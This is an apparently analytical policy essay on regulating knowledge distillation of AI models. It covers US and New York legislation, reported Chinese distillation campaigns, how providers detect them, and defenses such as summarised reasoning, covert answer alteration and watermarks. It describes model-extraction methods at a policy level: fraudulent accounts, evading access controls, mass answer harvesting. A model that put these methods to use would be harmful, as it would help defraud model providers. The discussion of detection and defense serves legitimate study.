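Export rules can restrict sharing knowledge even within the country. Under the "deemed export" rule, an American company or university may need a license to share controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States. In the 1999 version that Fletcher described, even a conversation could count as an export. That version exempted software that was publicly available or came from fundamental research, unless it was encryption software. Deemed export rules still limit what some academics may tell certain foreign colleagues.

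If distillation research had the usual exemptions, an export rule would hardly affect published papers. It would apply to a company's unpublished methods, but the company might be able to escape the rule by publishing them. This would give companies a reason to publish their methods even if the government wanted to stop capabilities from spreading. Removing the exemptions would eliminate that incentive but invite a lawsuit like Bernstein's. The rule would also let Americans share new methods with one another and would not stop research in other countries.

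#### Patents and funding

The Invention Secrecy Act remains in force, but it applies to inventions that someone seeks to patent. It suits a field where inventors need patents to make money. A distillation researcher can post a paper online without applying for a patent, and a company can use a method privately for years.

A government can also stop paying for research. In 2014 the United States paused funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, which can make a pathogen more dangerous. Scher stressed in his talk that people often misdescribe this as a pause on the research itself. The funding pause lasted until 2017, when the government replaced it with a review process. In May 2025, an executive order again suspended federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind.

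Withholding public funding raises fewer free speech problems than forbidding publication. It can have a large effect in biology, where many laboratories depend on public money, but the companies with the strongest teacher models do not depend on it.

### Publishing and private development

Keeping research secret can work when few people know a result and they agree not to share it. Around 1940, physicists led by Leo Szilard began withholding papers that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. Mark and Scher recount that one unpublished paper showed graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Withholding that one result may have set them back badly, even though the basic science was already public.

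A ban on publishing distillation research might sometimes have a similar effect, especially for results that spare others failed experiments. A developer who had not read Liu and colleagues might spend months learning that distillation from an outside teacher can do worse than GRPO. But the physicists were a small community with a common enemy, whereas distillation researchers work for competing companies and countries, and many do not think their work is dangerous.

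Researchers at Google, Microsoft, Apple, Salesforce and Alibaba have published work on distillation. Under a publishing ban, these companies would keep their own findings but could no longer learn from one another's papers. University researchers would lose more, because they depend on published work and rarely have access to a company's best models.

Scher estimates that if the leading groups stopped publishing and leaking their methods, outsiders might be limited to public knowledge several months behind the frontier. The companies' advantage would probably not last, because employees take what they know to new jobs, and Scher doubts that corporate security could withstand a well-funded state. A publishing ban would therefore tend to leave new methods with a few companies at first, and later with the governments best at stealing them.

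The rule would also deprive the regulator of evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency searches scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and Scher suggests doing the same for AI. But this would work only against people who kept publishing. The regulator would also lose independent tests of companies' claims. Liu and colleagues could check how much compute on-policy distillation saved because Thinking Machines Lab had published its results. Without such papers, an agency deciding which methods to restrict would depend heavily on what companies chose to tell it.

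The order in which a government introduces its rules matters. If it restricted publishing and funding first, as Scher and colleagues suggest, companies could continue their private research with less competition from universities until inspections began. A government worried about this could instead begin by placing auditors in the leading companies and requiring those companies to report new methods confidentially.

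The auditors would miss small projects elsewhere, which could still distill open-weight models. But only the owner of a closed model can read its full output probabilities and use them to train a student. Private research that combines new methods with the strongest closed teachers would therefore happen mostly inside a few companies that the auditors could identify in advance.

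## Writing a rule against acts of distillation

A restriction on acts of distillation applies whether or not the method is new, so its drafter doesn't need to list known techniques. The drafter must instead describe what a developer does with somebody's model, which means deciding which teacher and student models the rule covers, what must pass from teacher to student, whose permission makes the distillation lawful, how large the operation must be and whether the developer's purpose matters.

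A New York bill that passed in 2025 treated distillation as a cheap way to build a dangerous model, regardless of whether the teacher model's owner permitted it. Two bills in Congress instead treat distillation as a wrong against that owner, so whether they apply depends almost entirely on permission.

### New York's distillation clause

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, placed safety duties on companies that develop frontier models. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost above $100 million. The definition also covered any model produced by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model, if the new model's compute cost more than $5 million. The act defined knowledge distillation as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with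 similar or equivalent capabilities".

The act did not forbid distillation. Before releasing a covered model, a large developer had to publish a safety protocol, keep records of its tests and guard against "critical harm", such as a biological attack that killed or seriously injured a hundred people. It made sense for the act to cover distilled models, because a student model might acquire its teacher's dangerous abilities for far less than $100 million.

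DeepSeek quoted $5.6 million for training V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so at those prices the $5 million floor corresponds to roughly 3% of the 10^26 threshold. Most distillation in post-training costs far less than $5 million, so the clause didn't cover it. The Qwen team's 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation, for example, would have cost about $3,600 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. The act counted only the "final training run", so it presumably left out the cost of training the student's base model. It may also have left out the cost of generating a teacher's answers in advance, while including the cost of a teacher that scores the student's work during training.

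The duties also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A new company that spent $20 million distilling a rival's best model would have built a frontier model without taking on any of the duties. In practice the clause mostly covered large companies that distilled their own models.

New York later removed the distillation language from its law. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaced the 2025 text with a new article, and the governor signed the final version in March 2026. The enacted definitions, which take effect on January 1, 2027, appear in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*. None of the sixteen definitions mentions distillation. Under them, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, regardless of its training cost.

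That total includes the compute for any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning a developer applies to an earlier model. A student's total therefore seems to include the compute of the base model it started from, but not the compute of its teacher. If a developer uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a new model on the output of a teacher that took 2 × 10^26, the student's total is 5 × 10^24 and the law does not cover it. A drafter could close this gap by adding the teacher's compute to the student's. Every phone-sized student of a frontier model would then count as a frontier model too, so the rule would still need a floor like the one in the 2025 text.

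The enacted version also dropped a provision that could have covered distillation campaigns. The 2025 text treated unauthorized use of a frontier model as a safety incident if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and it required the developer to report the incident within 72 hours. The enacted version counts unauthorized access only if it involves the model's weights and someone dies or is injured. Distillation of a closed model doesn't qualify because it never involves access to the weights.

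### The bills in Congress

Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on April 15, 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later without opposition. In June, Huizenga proposed attaching it to a larger bill. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) put the Commerce Department in charge instead of the State Department. The act was still not law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it.

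The Senate counterpart is S. 5252, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act. Senator Hagerty and three colleagues from both parties introduced it on August 5, and the Senate referred it to the Banking Committee.

Both bills prohibit what they call a "model extraction attack". This is the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities "to replicate, develop, train, or improve" another model, under any of three conditions:

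1. The developer gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic limits.
2. The developer uses false or unauthorized credentials.
3. The developer breaks terms that specifically prohibit using the model's output or interactions to train or improve another model.

Anyone who follows the owner's terms or has the owner's permission is exempt. The table compares the bills with New York's abandoned clause.

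| | RAISE Act, 2025 text | H.R. 8283 and S. 5252 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Any model above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | A closed model with a US owner |
| Student | A smaller model with similar capabilities | Any other AI model |
| Transfer | Supervised training that uses the teacher or its output | "Extracting" the teacher's capabilities |
| Permission | Irrelevant | A complete defense |
| Scale | More than $5 million in compute for the student | No minimum |
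| Purpose | Irrelevant | To replicate, develop, train or improve another model |
| Who faces consequences | Large developers operating in New York | Foreign people and organizations |

The two federal definitions are nearly identical, but they differ on whose terms count. The House bill counts terms set by the owner or an "authorized provider", such as a cloud company that resells access. The Senate bill counts only the owner's terms, so a ban that appeared only in the reseller's contract would have no effect under that bill.

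The bills differ much more in their consequences for offenders. Under H.R. 8283, a committee of officials votes on whether to add each offender to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American technology. The president may also freeze an offender's US property. Under S. 5252, Commerce must add every offender it identifies to the list and the president must freeze the offender's property, unless he certifies that a waiver is in the national interest. Just Security defends the House approach, arguing that the president has leverage over a company only while he can still choose whether to punish it.

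The House bill also has an awkward timetable. Officials have 180 days to assess past attacks and 210 days to make their first Entity List decisions, but they may base those decisions only on attacks that happen after the assessment. If the assessment took the full 180 days, the first decisions would cover only one month of attacks.

### What the White House means by distillation

The bills contain almost nothing about scale, which is central to the White House's description of the problem. Its April memo, NSTM-4, signed by science adviser Michael Kratsios, is about "industrial-scale campaigns". According to Just Security, the memo commits the administration to sharing information about such campaigns with companies, developing defenses with them and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The memo creates no penalties, so it can use vague terms that a statute would have to define.

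The memo also says that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted in Defense One, 2026), although they can look comparable on some tests at a fraction of the cost. If a rule against foreign campaigns borrowed New York's requirement of similar or equivalent capabilities, every accused company could quote the government's memo to argue that its model doesn't meet that requirement.

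The White House's June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is even vaguer. It tells agencies to help companies guard against "malicious distillation attacks" but does not include distillation among the eleven terms it defines.

According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (July 2026), the administration in practice treats small-scale or authorized distillation as normal, and industrial-scale distillation through fraud, evasion or breach of terms as theft. The administration would consider a small project that breaks an owner's terms normal development, but under either bill it would be a model extraction attack.

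### How much is too much

The BLADE Act has "Large-scale" in its title, but its definition sets no minimum volume. Both bills mention volume only as evidence of purpose, along with coordinated use of several accounts, a focus on particular abilities, and timing that matches the development of another model.

The lack of a minimum matters because the bills cover not only companies based in China, Russia and other listed countries, but also any other foreign person who carries out a model extraction attack. Suppose a university laboratory in Paris trained a small model on answers from a US company's model, against the company's terms, and published the results. If the Commerce Department identified the laboratory in its assessment, S. 5252 would require the department to put the laboratory on the Entity List. Officials would probably not look for such cases, but once they found one, they would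 have little choice unless the president granted a waiver.

A numerical threshold would protect the laboratory, but choosing one is hard. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for exchanges with its Claude models: 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. The Shanghai academics used about 5,000 answers from o1, well below all three. But for a research paper, Chi and colleagues at Microsoft collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts, which is more than the DeepSeek figure. A limit low enough to cover the exchanges attributed to DeepSeek would also cover that research, if the researchers lacked permission.

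The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much a student model learns, since an exchange can be one word or a long worked solution. The DeepSeek figure comes from a single provider, while the US agencies accuse the company of distilling twelve models. Scale would work better as a factor in setting the penalty, alongside evidence of how the developer got access, than as part of the definition of the offense.

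Inferring purpose from conduct is more promising under a rule against acts of distillation than under a research restriction, because a provider can observe the conduct. Mistakes are still likely. A company comparing chatbots before buying one might send thousands of difficult questions on one subject from several accounts, which would match three of the listed signs. The timing of the questions would probably not match the development of a new model, but investigators could only tell this if they knew the company was not building one.

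### What counts as a transfer

"Extracting" capabilities could mean collecting a teacher model's answers or training a student model on them. The teacher's owner can see the collecting, but any damage comes from the training. If the rule requires training, investigators must prove what happened on the developer's own machines. If it requires only collecting answers while intending to train on them, a company that abandoned the project before training would still be guilty. The bills seem closer to the second version, since they allow officials to infer the purpose from patterns of use.

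The rule should also apply at every stage of training. CNAS explains that developers can use a teacher's output in both main phases, including pretraining. The bills cover both phases because they name no method or stage. New York's clause named a method and a direction, and common forms of distillation fit neither. The table applies both definitions to the difficult cases. For the bills, it assumes a foreign developer and a US teacher whose terms forbid using its output to train any other model.

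| | RAISE Act, 2025 text | H.R. 8283 and S. 5252 |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy training | Depends on the version | Yes |
| Student as large as its teacher | No | Yes |
| Teacher used only as a judge | Probably not | Probably |
| Self-distillation | No | Only if the closed model supplies solutions or feedback |
| AI-written text from the web | Unclear | Probably not |

The version of on-policy training by Agarwal and colleagues could count as supervised learning, while the one by Thinking Machines Lab is closer to reinforcement learning. Under New York's definition, two engineers using the same teacher and student models could therefore have different legal duties depending on how they wrote the training code. Replacing "supervised learning technique" with "training technique" would solve this.

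New York's definition required a larger teacher and a smaller student, but Liu and colleagues got their largest saving with a teacher and student of the same size. Size is also hard to check, because owners rarely publish how many parameters a closed model has. The definition also required the student's capabilities to be "similar or equivalent" to the teacher's. A student that combines several specialists may be better overall than any one of its teachers, so its developer could argue that the definition does not cover it.

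A teacher model's grades are part of its output, but developers usually train on grades by reinforcement learning, so a rule limited to "supervised" training would not cover them. Under the bills, a developer would have only a weak argument that grades do not extract a capability, because they convey the teacher's ability to recognize good work, and Sokhansanj counts the use of judges and verifiers as a form of distillation. The case is harder if a developer trains several versions of a model without a teacher, asks a closed model to grade them and releases the best. The developer does not train on the grades, but the closed model still helped to "improve" the product. A drafter could cover this practice by writing "train or select", or exclude it by exempting testing.

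**Self-distillation** needs nobody's permission, so the bills do not apply to it unless someone else's closed model generated the reference solutions. New York's definition would exclude it even then, because the teacher and student are the same size.

Many public web pages now contain text written by AI, and a developer that collects them trains partly on the output of other companies' models. New York's definition did not require the developer to know this. A company could argue that general pretraining is not supervised and does not apply distillation to any particular model, but the definition did not settle the point. The bills more clearly exclude this practice, because someone who collects public pages has no account to misuse, breaks no access control and has usually not agreed to the model owner's terms.

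That is the right result for accidental collection, but it may also let off a company that knowingly trains on answers someone else obtained by fraud. The bills punish foreign companies that sell access to forbidden accounts, but do not clearly punish a company that only receives the data. A rule could cover such a company by making it an offense to train on answers it knows were obtained by fraud.

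Neither bill covers distillation from open-weight teachers, so neither would apply to Moonshot's alleged use of GPT-oss-20b. New York's clause could have covered such a case if the teacher was large enough.

### Should breaking a company's terms be enough?

Critics mainly object to the third condition in the bills, which turns a breach of contract into grounds for federal sanctions. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to fix the AI model theft bill* (2026) supports H.R. 8283 in general but says that the bill's definition is too broad because it relies so heavily on terms of service. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, explains that these terms are an uncertain basis for sanctions because they are private contracts that vary between companies and can change often. A company could therefore widen a federal offense by changing its terms.

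Terms also differ in what they forbid. Where they forbid only the training of competitors, a foreign phone maker that distilled a closed model into an assistant for its own phones might not count as one, and the bills' exemption could then protect it at any scale. Even if it did count, officials would have to decide whether a ban on training competitors "specifically" prohibits training another model, as the third condition requires.

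Sokhansanj adds that the idea of theft has no clear limit if every breach of terms counts. Distillation also fits poorly under existing property law. Copyright protects a model's code, which a distiller never sees, and protects AI-written answers only where a person contributed enough to them. Trade secret law requires a secret, but any customer can get ordinary answers. The nearest precedent is *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court allowed a claim over the mass collection of online insurance quotes, but that case involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code. In Sokhansanj's view, the argument would be stronger if distillers had obtained a model's hidden reasoning or token probabilities, but there is no evidence that they have.

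American hacking law already distinguishes violating a service's terms from gaining unauthorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court interpreted the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to depend on whether someone was allowed into part of a system, not why they used it. Sokhansanj concludes that an ordinary breach of terms generally doesn't violate the Act, though using false identities to return after a provider has cut off access might. Courts have upheld convictions of people who entered others' credentials on a public website to get protected records.

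Supporters reply that the third condition covers only terms that specifically prohibit training, so sharing a password or posting spam would not meet it. The Center for Data Innovation agrees with them that current hacking and trade secret laws are probably too weak against large, state-backed campaigns. Supporters also argue that without the third condition, a foreign company could open accounts in its own name, from a country where the service is available, and distill as much as it liked.

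That last reply is the best reason to keep the third condition, but owners can largely handle the problem themselves. An owner that knows who its customer is can close the account. If the customer comes back under another name, the first two conditions apply. The campaigns that prompted the bills reportedly relied on fraudulent accounts, so those two conditions would already cover them. The third condition therefore adds little against the main targets, while exposing researchers and small developers to severe penalties.

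A drafter who wants to exclude simple breaches of contract would also have to remove "contractual" from the first condition, which covers anyone who gets around "technical, contractual, or other access controls". Otherwise, a prosecutor could read a ban on training as a contractual control.

The experts in 何's article would limit the offense to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction of a model's capabilities, and would add protection for open-source development and safety research. A clause along these lines could read:

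> No person may train or select a general-purpose model using the outputs, probabilities or judgments of a closed model if the person knows that someone systematically obtained them by using a false identity, evading a technical restriction or returning after the owner closed an account.

This wording covers on-policy methods, students the same size as their teachers, and teachers used as judges. It excludes AI-written text that a developer collects from the web by chance, but includes data that the developer knows came from fraud. The Paris laboratory would not break the rule if it used its own name and stopped when the owner told it to. Courts or officials would still have to interpret "systematically", and could consider volume, duration and coordination together.

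The clause would suit someone who wanted to protect owners or stop covert copying. Keeping a capability from spreading at all would take an export license requirement that applies even if the owner agrees. Stopping capabilities from growing would take a rule closer to New York's, which applies regardless of permission.

### Whether the rule is fair

The companies asking for protection built their models on other people's work, and critics object to giving them rights they did not respect when others held them. Sokhansanj notes that the leading developers have benefited from open-source software, published research, human writing and their users' data. Letting these developers keep using such sources while stopping others from learning from their models would concentrate control of AI in fewer companies.

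Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) makes the same complaint about Anthropic. A group of authors accused the company of downloading about 7 million pirated books to train its models, and in September 2025 it agreed to a proposed $1.5 billion settlement. When Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distillation in February 2026, Elon Musk mocked it for complaining that others had stolen what it had stolen itself. Musk has testified in court that his own company, xAI, distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distill one another's models.

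The authors' case is useful to a drafter because the court separated learning from acquisition. It ruled that training on lawfully acquired books might be fair use, but let the claims about pirated copies go ahead. A distillation rule based on false identities and evasion would follow the same principle, since it would restrict how a developer obtains a model's answers, not learning from them. A rule based on breach of terms is harder to defend on this ground because it lets model owners forbid the learning itself.

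Supporters of the bills can reply that it doesn't matter whether companies such as Anthropic deserve protection. An earlier article in Just Security bases its case for government action on the country's own security interest in keeping these capabilities from China's military and intelligence services. This reply has some force, but it doesn't fit the bills well, because both would allow the same transfer with the owner's consent.

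China's government rejects the accusations and objects to the rule. In July 2026 its commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. In September the ministry replied to the three US agencies' advisory. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called distillation a neutral technique, accused the United States of double standards and of trying to preserve a monopoly on computing power, and threatened "resolute countermeasures". It also offered to discuss AI with the United States on equal terms.

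As evidence of a double standard, the ministry says American companies have distilled many Chinese models. Fudan University's example is Composer 2, a coding model that the American company behind the Cursor editor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This case only loosely resembles the alleged campaigns. Moonshot had released Kimi's weights, so Cursor needed no false accounts, and it started from those weights instead of training a separate student model on Kimi's output.

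The bills do contain a double standard, though. They define an owner as a US person and penalize only foreigners. An American company could use false accounts to distill a closed model from a Chinese company or an American rival without breaking either bill. A drafter could fix this by protecting closed models whoever owns them and applying the rule to domestic companies too. American developers might resist, given what Musk said about common practice. But Chinese officials have said they are open to acting against theft of intellectual property, and they would find it harder to reject a rule that also protected Chinese companies.

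## Detecting and punishing acts of distillation

To enforce a rule against acts of distillation, someone must first detect one and link it to a company. When the teacher is a closed model, its owner usually has the best chance of doing this, because the requests reach servers that the owner or a business partner controls. But the owner cannot see what a customer does with the answers. To find out, an investigator would need to examine the student model, its training code and data, or the chips that trained it.

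### What the teacher's owner sees

CNAS divides the owner's evidence into four kinds: the content of the prompts, the identity behind the account, the network the requests come from, and the customer's behavior over time. Prompts alone rarely show whether a customer is distilling the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business might send that prompt, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

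The volume from each account may not look unusual. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 came from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 700 per account. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* describes a later campaign that Anthropic linked to Alibaba, in which more than 25,000 accounts produced 28.8 million exchanges in 45 days. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, and a programmer using Claude all day could easily exceed it.

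Evidence that connects accounts to each other is the most useful for detecting distillation. The accounts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in identical patterns with coordinated timing. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with as much traffic as a large business would generate.

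A model's owner often sees only part of a distillation campaign. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to other companies' closed models, and when someone uses Claude through Amazon's service, the request goes to Amazon. CNAS quotes Amazon's promise not to share prompts or answers with the models' developers. Other services route each request to whichever model offers the best price or performance, and may send it under their own credentials. Unauthorized resellers deliberately hide their customers' identities. Whoever hosts the model still receives the prompt, but may not know who wrote it or what the same person asked elsewhere.

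Companies could fill some of these gaps by sharing what they see. According to CNAS, American companies hesitate partly because they are unsure whether sharing would break antitrust law or the Stored Communications Act, which limits what a provider may disclose about its customers. CNAS proposes federal guidance and a shared database of hashes, short codes computed from prompts. Two companies could then see that they had received the same prompt without showing it to each other. Legislators could explicitly permit this sharing in a distillation law, which might help detection more than a longer definition of the offense would.

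### The documented campaigns

Nearly all the published figures come from companies that own the teacher models or from the US government.

| Source of the allegation | Accused | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
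| Google, February 2026 | Nobody by name | Over 100,000 prompts in one campaign |
| Anthropic, later in 2026 | Operators linked to Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges from April 22 to June 5 |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI | Billions of tokens across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024 |

Anthropic expressed high confidence in its February attributions. It compared IP addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind the requests. In some cases, other companies had seen the same behavior. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched data from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff.

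The MiniMax case was the most complete, because Anthropic found the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. The campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic switched to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also try new models quickly, so the switch alone is weak evidence, but combined with the product plans it is good evidence that MiniMax wanted Claude's answers for training.

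Even then, Anthropic's records show only that someone collected answers, and they may include requests made for other reasons. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, so counting everything those accounts sent would overstate the campaign. The three agencies' account of MiniMax also includes its staff's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for internal software development. That use may have broken Anthropic's terms, but it is distillation only if the output was also used to train a model.

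The agencies' advisory accuses more companies and links the accusations to particular products. It alleges that StepFun used Claude and GPT models to improve its Step 4 model, and that Z.AI had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. It also says the Chinese government was "likely" aware. Because the advisory's list of DeepSeek's teacher models contains impossible dates, readers have reason to want the underlying evidence before relying on any single entry.

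Anthropic published more accusations that month. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that the company disrupted campaigns by seven China-based laboratories, including Xiaomi, which is not one of the six the agencies named. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), one distillation case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, the company's most capable. This fits the agencies' allegation that Moonshot took data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but it may not be independent confirmation because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities.

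Reuters found a different kind of evidence in the Chinese papers and patents it reviewed in November. AsiaOne describes an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored it, and then trained smaller Qwen models on it. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans for coordinating AI agents to train a smaller model to make such plans.

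These papers prove that the researchers trained student models on the answers, which server records cannot prove. But openly published work does not show that anyone used a false identity to get those answers. Under a rule that requires both deception and training, an investigator would need evidence of both for the same model.

The accused companies have said little in public, and Alibaba, Meituan and the university did not respond to Reuters. The Chinese embassy called the White House's April accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and the commerce ministry issued a blanket denial in July. The Alibaba paper contradicts that denial, though it does not support the allegations of fraud.

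### How much the copying contributed

Anthropic's accusations also support export controls on chips, a policy it favors. In its February post, it argued that Chinese progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that this strengthened the case for the controls. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Neither Anthropic nor the official has published a measurement of how much distillation contributed to Chinese progress.

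CNAS explains why such a measurement would be hard to make. Someone would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and outsiders have neither the data nor the starting model. For a leading model, the experiment would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't show how much distillation helped either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and science tests than on abstract puzzles, but this may be because coding and science are easier to distill or because Chinese developers put more effort into commercially useful skills.

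CNAS argues partly from the companies' behavior, saying they invested so much in these campaigns that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" if the campaigns were not paying off. This investment is good evidence that the companies expected a benefit, but not good evidence of how large the benefit was.

The volume was large enough to matter. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that DeepSeek's fine-tuning dataset for R1 contained 6.4 billion tokens. But DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, it collected between 1.4 billion and 3.6 billion tokens from Claude in that campaign, less than the R1 dataset.

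Better evidence may come from what happens when distillation becomes harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters. An anonymous source attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective defenses against distillation. If so, Z.AI was relying on answers it could no longer get. But this is one source's account of one delay, and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The crackdown also seems to have slowed the company without stopping it. The same week, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model and says performs as well as models three or four times larger.

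### What defenses have achieved

Model owners can withhold the most useful parts of a model's output, block suspicious requests, or alter or mark the answers. They have published more about withholding and blocking than about how well altering and marking work in practice.

#### Withholding and blocking

Many providers already restrict access to token probabilities and replace a model's reasoning with a summary. Anthropic tested how much the summaries help against distillation. 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summarized reasoning scored 71.8%.

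How good a defense that is depends on the student's score before distillation:

share of the gain removed = (score without the defense − score with it) / (score without the defense − starting score)

If the student started at 70%, the summaries removed 83% of what it would have gained, compared with only 28% if it started at 50%.

In 2026, Anthropic added stricter controls on who can read or alter Claude's reasoning, classifiers that detect attempts to extract it, and tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites "early evidence" that the new measures cut the amount of data that distillers collect by around 90% to 99%.

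Even a reduction this large could leave a useful amount of data. Cutting the estimated volume of the February campaigns by 90%, the low end of Anthropic's range, would leave 15 billion to 40 billion tokens, several times the size of the R1 dataset. Cutting it by 99%, the high end, would leave 1.5 billion to 4 billion, which is less than that dataset. The difference could matter a lot to a developer that needs billions of tokens.

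The defenses also affect legitimate customers. According to an Anthropic help page, some software may need adjustment, especially if it rewrites earlier parts of a conversation to save space. 许 reports that the classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, but a large share of flags could still be wrong if distillation is rare. If one request in 1,000 came from a distiller and the classifiers caught every such request, a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean that about half of all flagged requests were innocent. An automatic block may be acceptable at that rate, but a government should not impose sanctions based on a single flag.

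#### Altering the answers

A provider can make a teacher model much less useful for distillation by retraining it or rewriting its reasoning, as Zhan et al. and Ma et al. did. In commercial use, however, the provider may alter an honest customer's answers by mistake.

According to WinBuzzer (2026), Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that secretly altered its responses to suspected distillers. Researchers objected that the hidden changes could distort their evaluations of the model. Anthropic apologized and began visibly sending suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

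Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false positives. Anthropic concluded that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and that users should know which safeguards apply to them.

Three months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that American companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. A law that encouraged this would need to protect honest customers, who might otherwise never learn why their results were poor. It could let providers degrade answers only after other evidence had linked an account to a distillation campaign, and require them to notify affected customers who turned out to be innocent.

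#### Watermarks

A text watermark slightly changes how often a model chooses certain words. For example, the owner could use a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half and make the model favor one half, too weakly for readers to notice. A student model trained on enough of this text may pick up some of this preference.

To test a student, the owner would count the favored tokens in its writing. If the student had no connection to the watermark, about half its tokens would be favored ones. With n tokens, of which g are favored, the test statistic is

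z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

If 5,200 of 10,000 tokens are favored, z is 200/50, or 4. If each token were chosen independently, a result that high would occur by chance about once in 30,000 tests. Tokens in real text are not fully independent, so an investigator would want a larger sample and a comparison with other models.

A watermark could provide evidence that a student model had learned from marked text. It doesn't prevent that learning, and it doesn't show whether the developer obtained the text by fraud, bought it or found it on public web pages.

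#### No common test of failure

Companies and researchers have no shared standard for deciding when a defense has failed, the question Libon and colleagues named their paper after. Anthropic alone has reported a reduction in collected data, a difference in a student model's test score and a false positive rate, which all measure different things. A provider could cut the collected data by 95% and still let others copy the abilities it most wanted to protect. It could also make every student model perform badly by giving all its customers bad answers.

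A useful standard would specify the student model, the amount of data, the starting score and the largest acceptable loss for ordinary users. It would also have to state whether the goal is to protect one provider or all of them. Anthropic warns that distillers will move to less protected services, so a defense could succeed by its owner's measurements while the total amount of distillation stayed the same. Without such a standard, a court would have nothing to measure safeguards against if a law required "reasonable" ones or made an offense depend on evading an "effective" one.

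### The size of the training run

Inspectors could also look for distillation on the developer's computers. The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require no approval for training runs below 10^22 FLOP. Above that threshold, the host country would have to report the run, submit the training code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The treaty would cap training at 10^24 FLOP for new models and 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty.

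At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training a student with 70 billion parameters once on 4 billion tokens of a teacher's answers takes

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) = 1.68 × 10^21 FLOP

This is about a sixth of the monitored threshold and less than 2% of the post-training limit.

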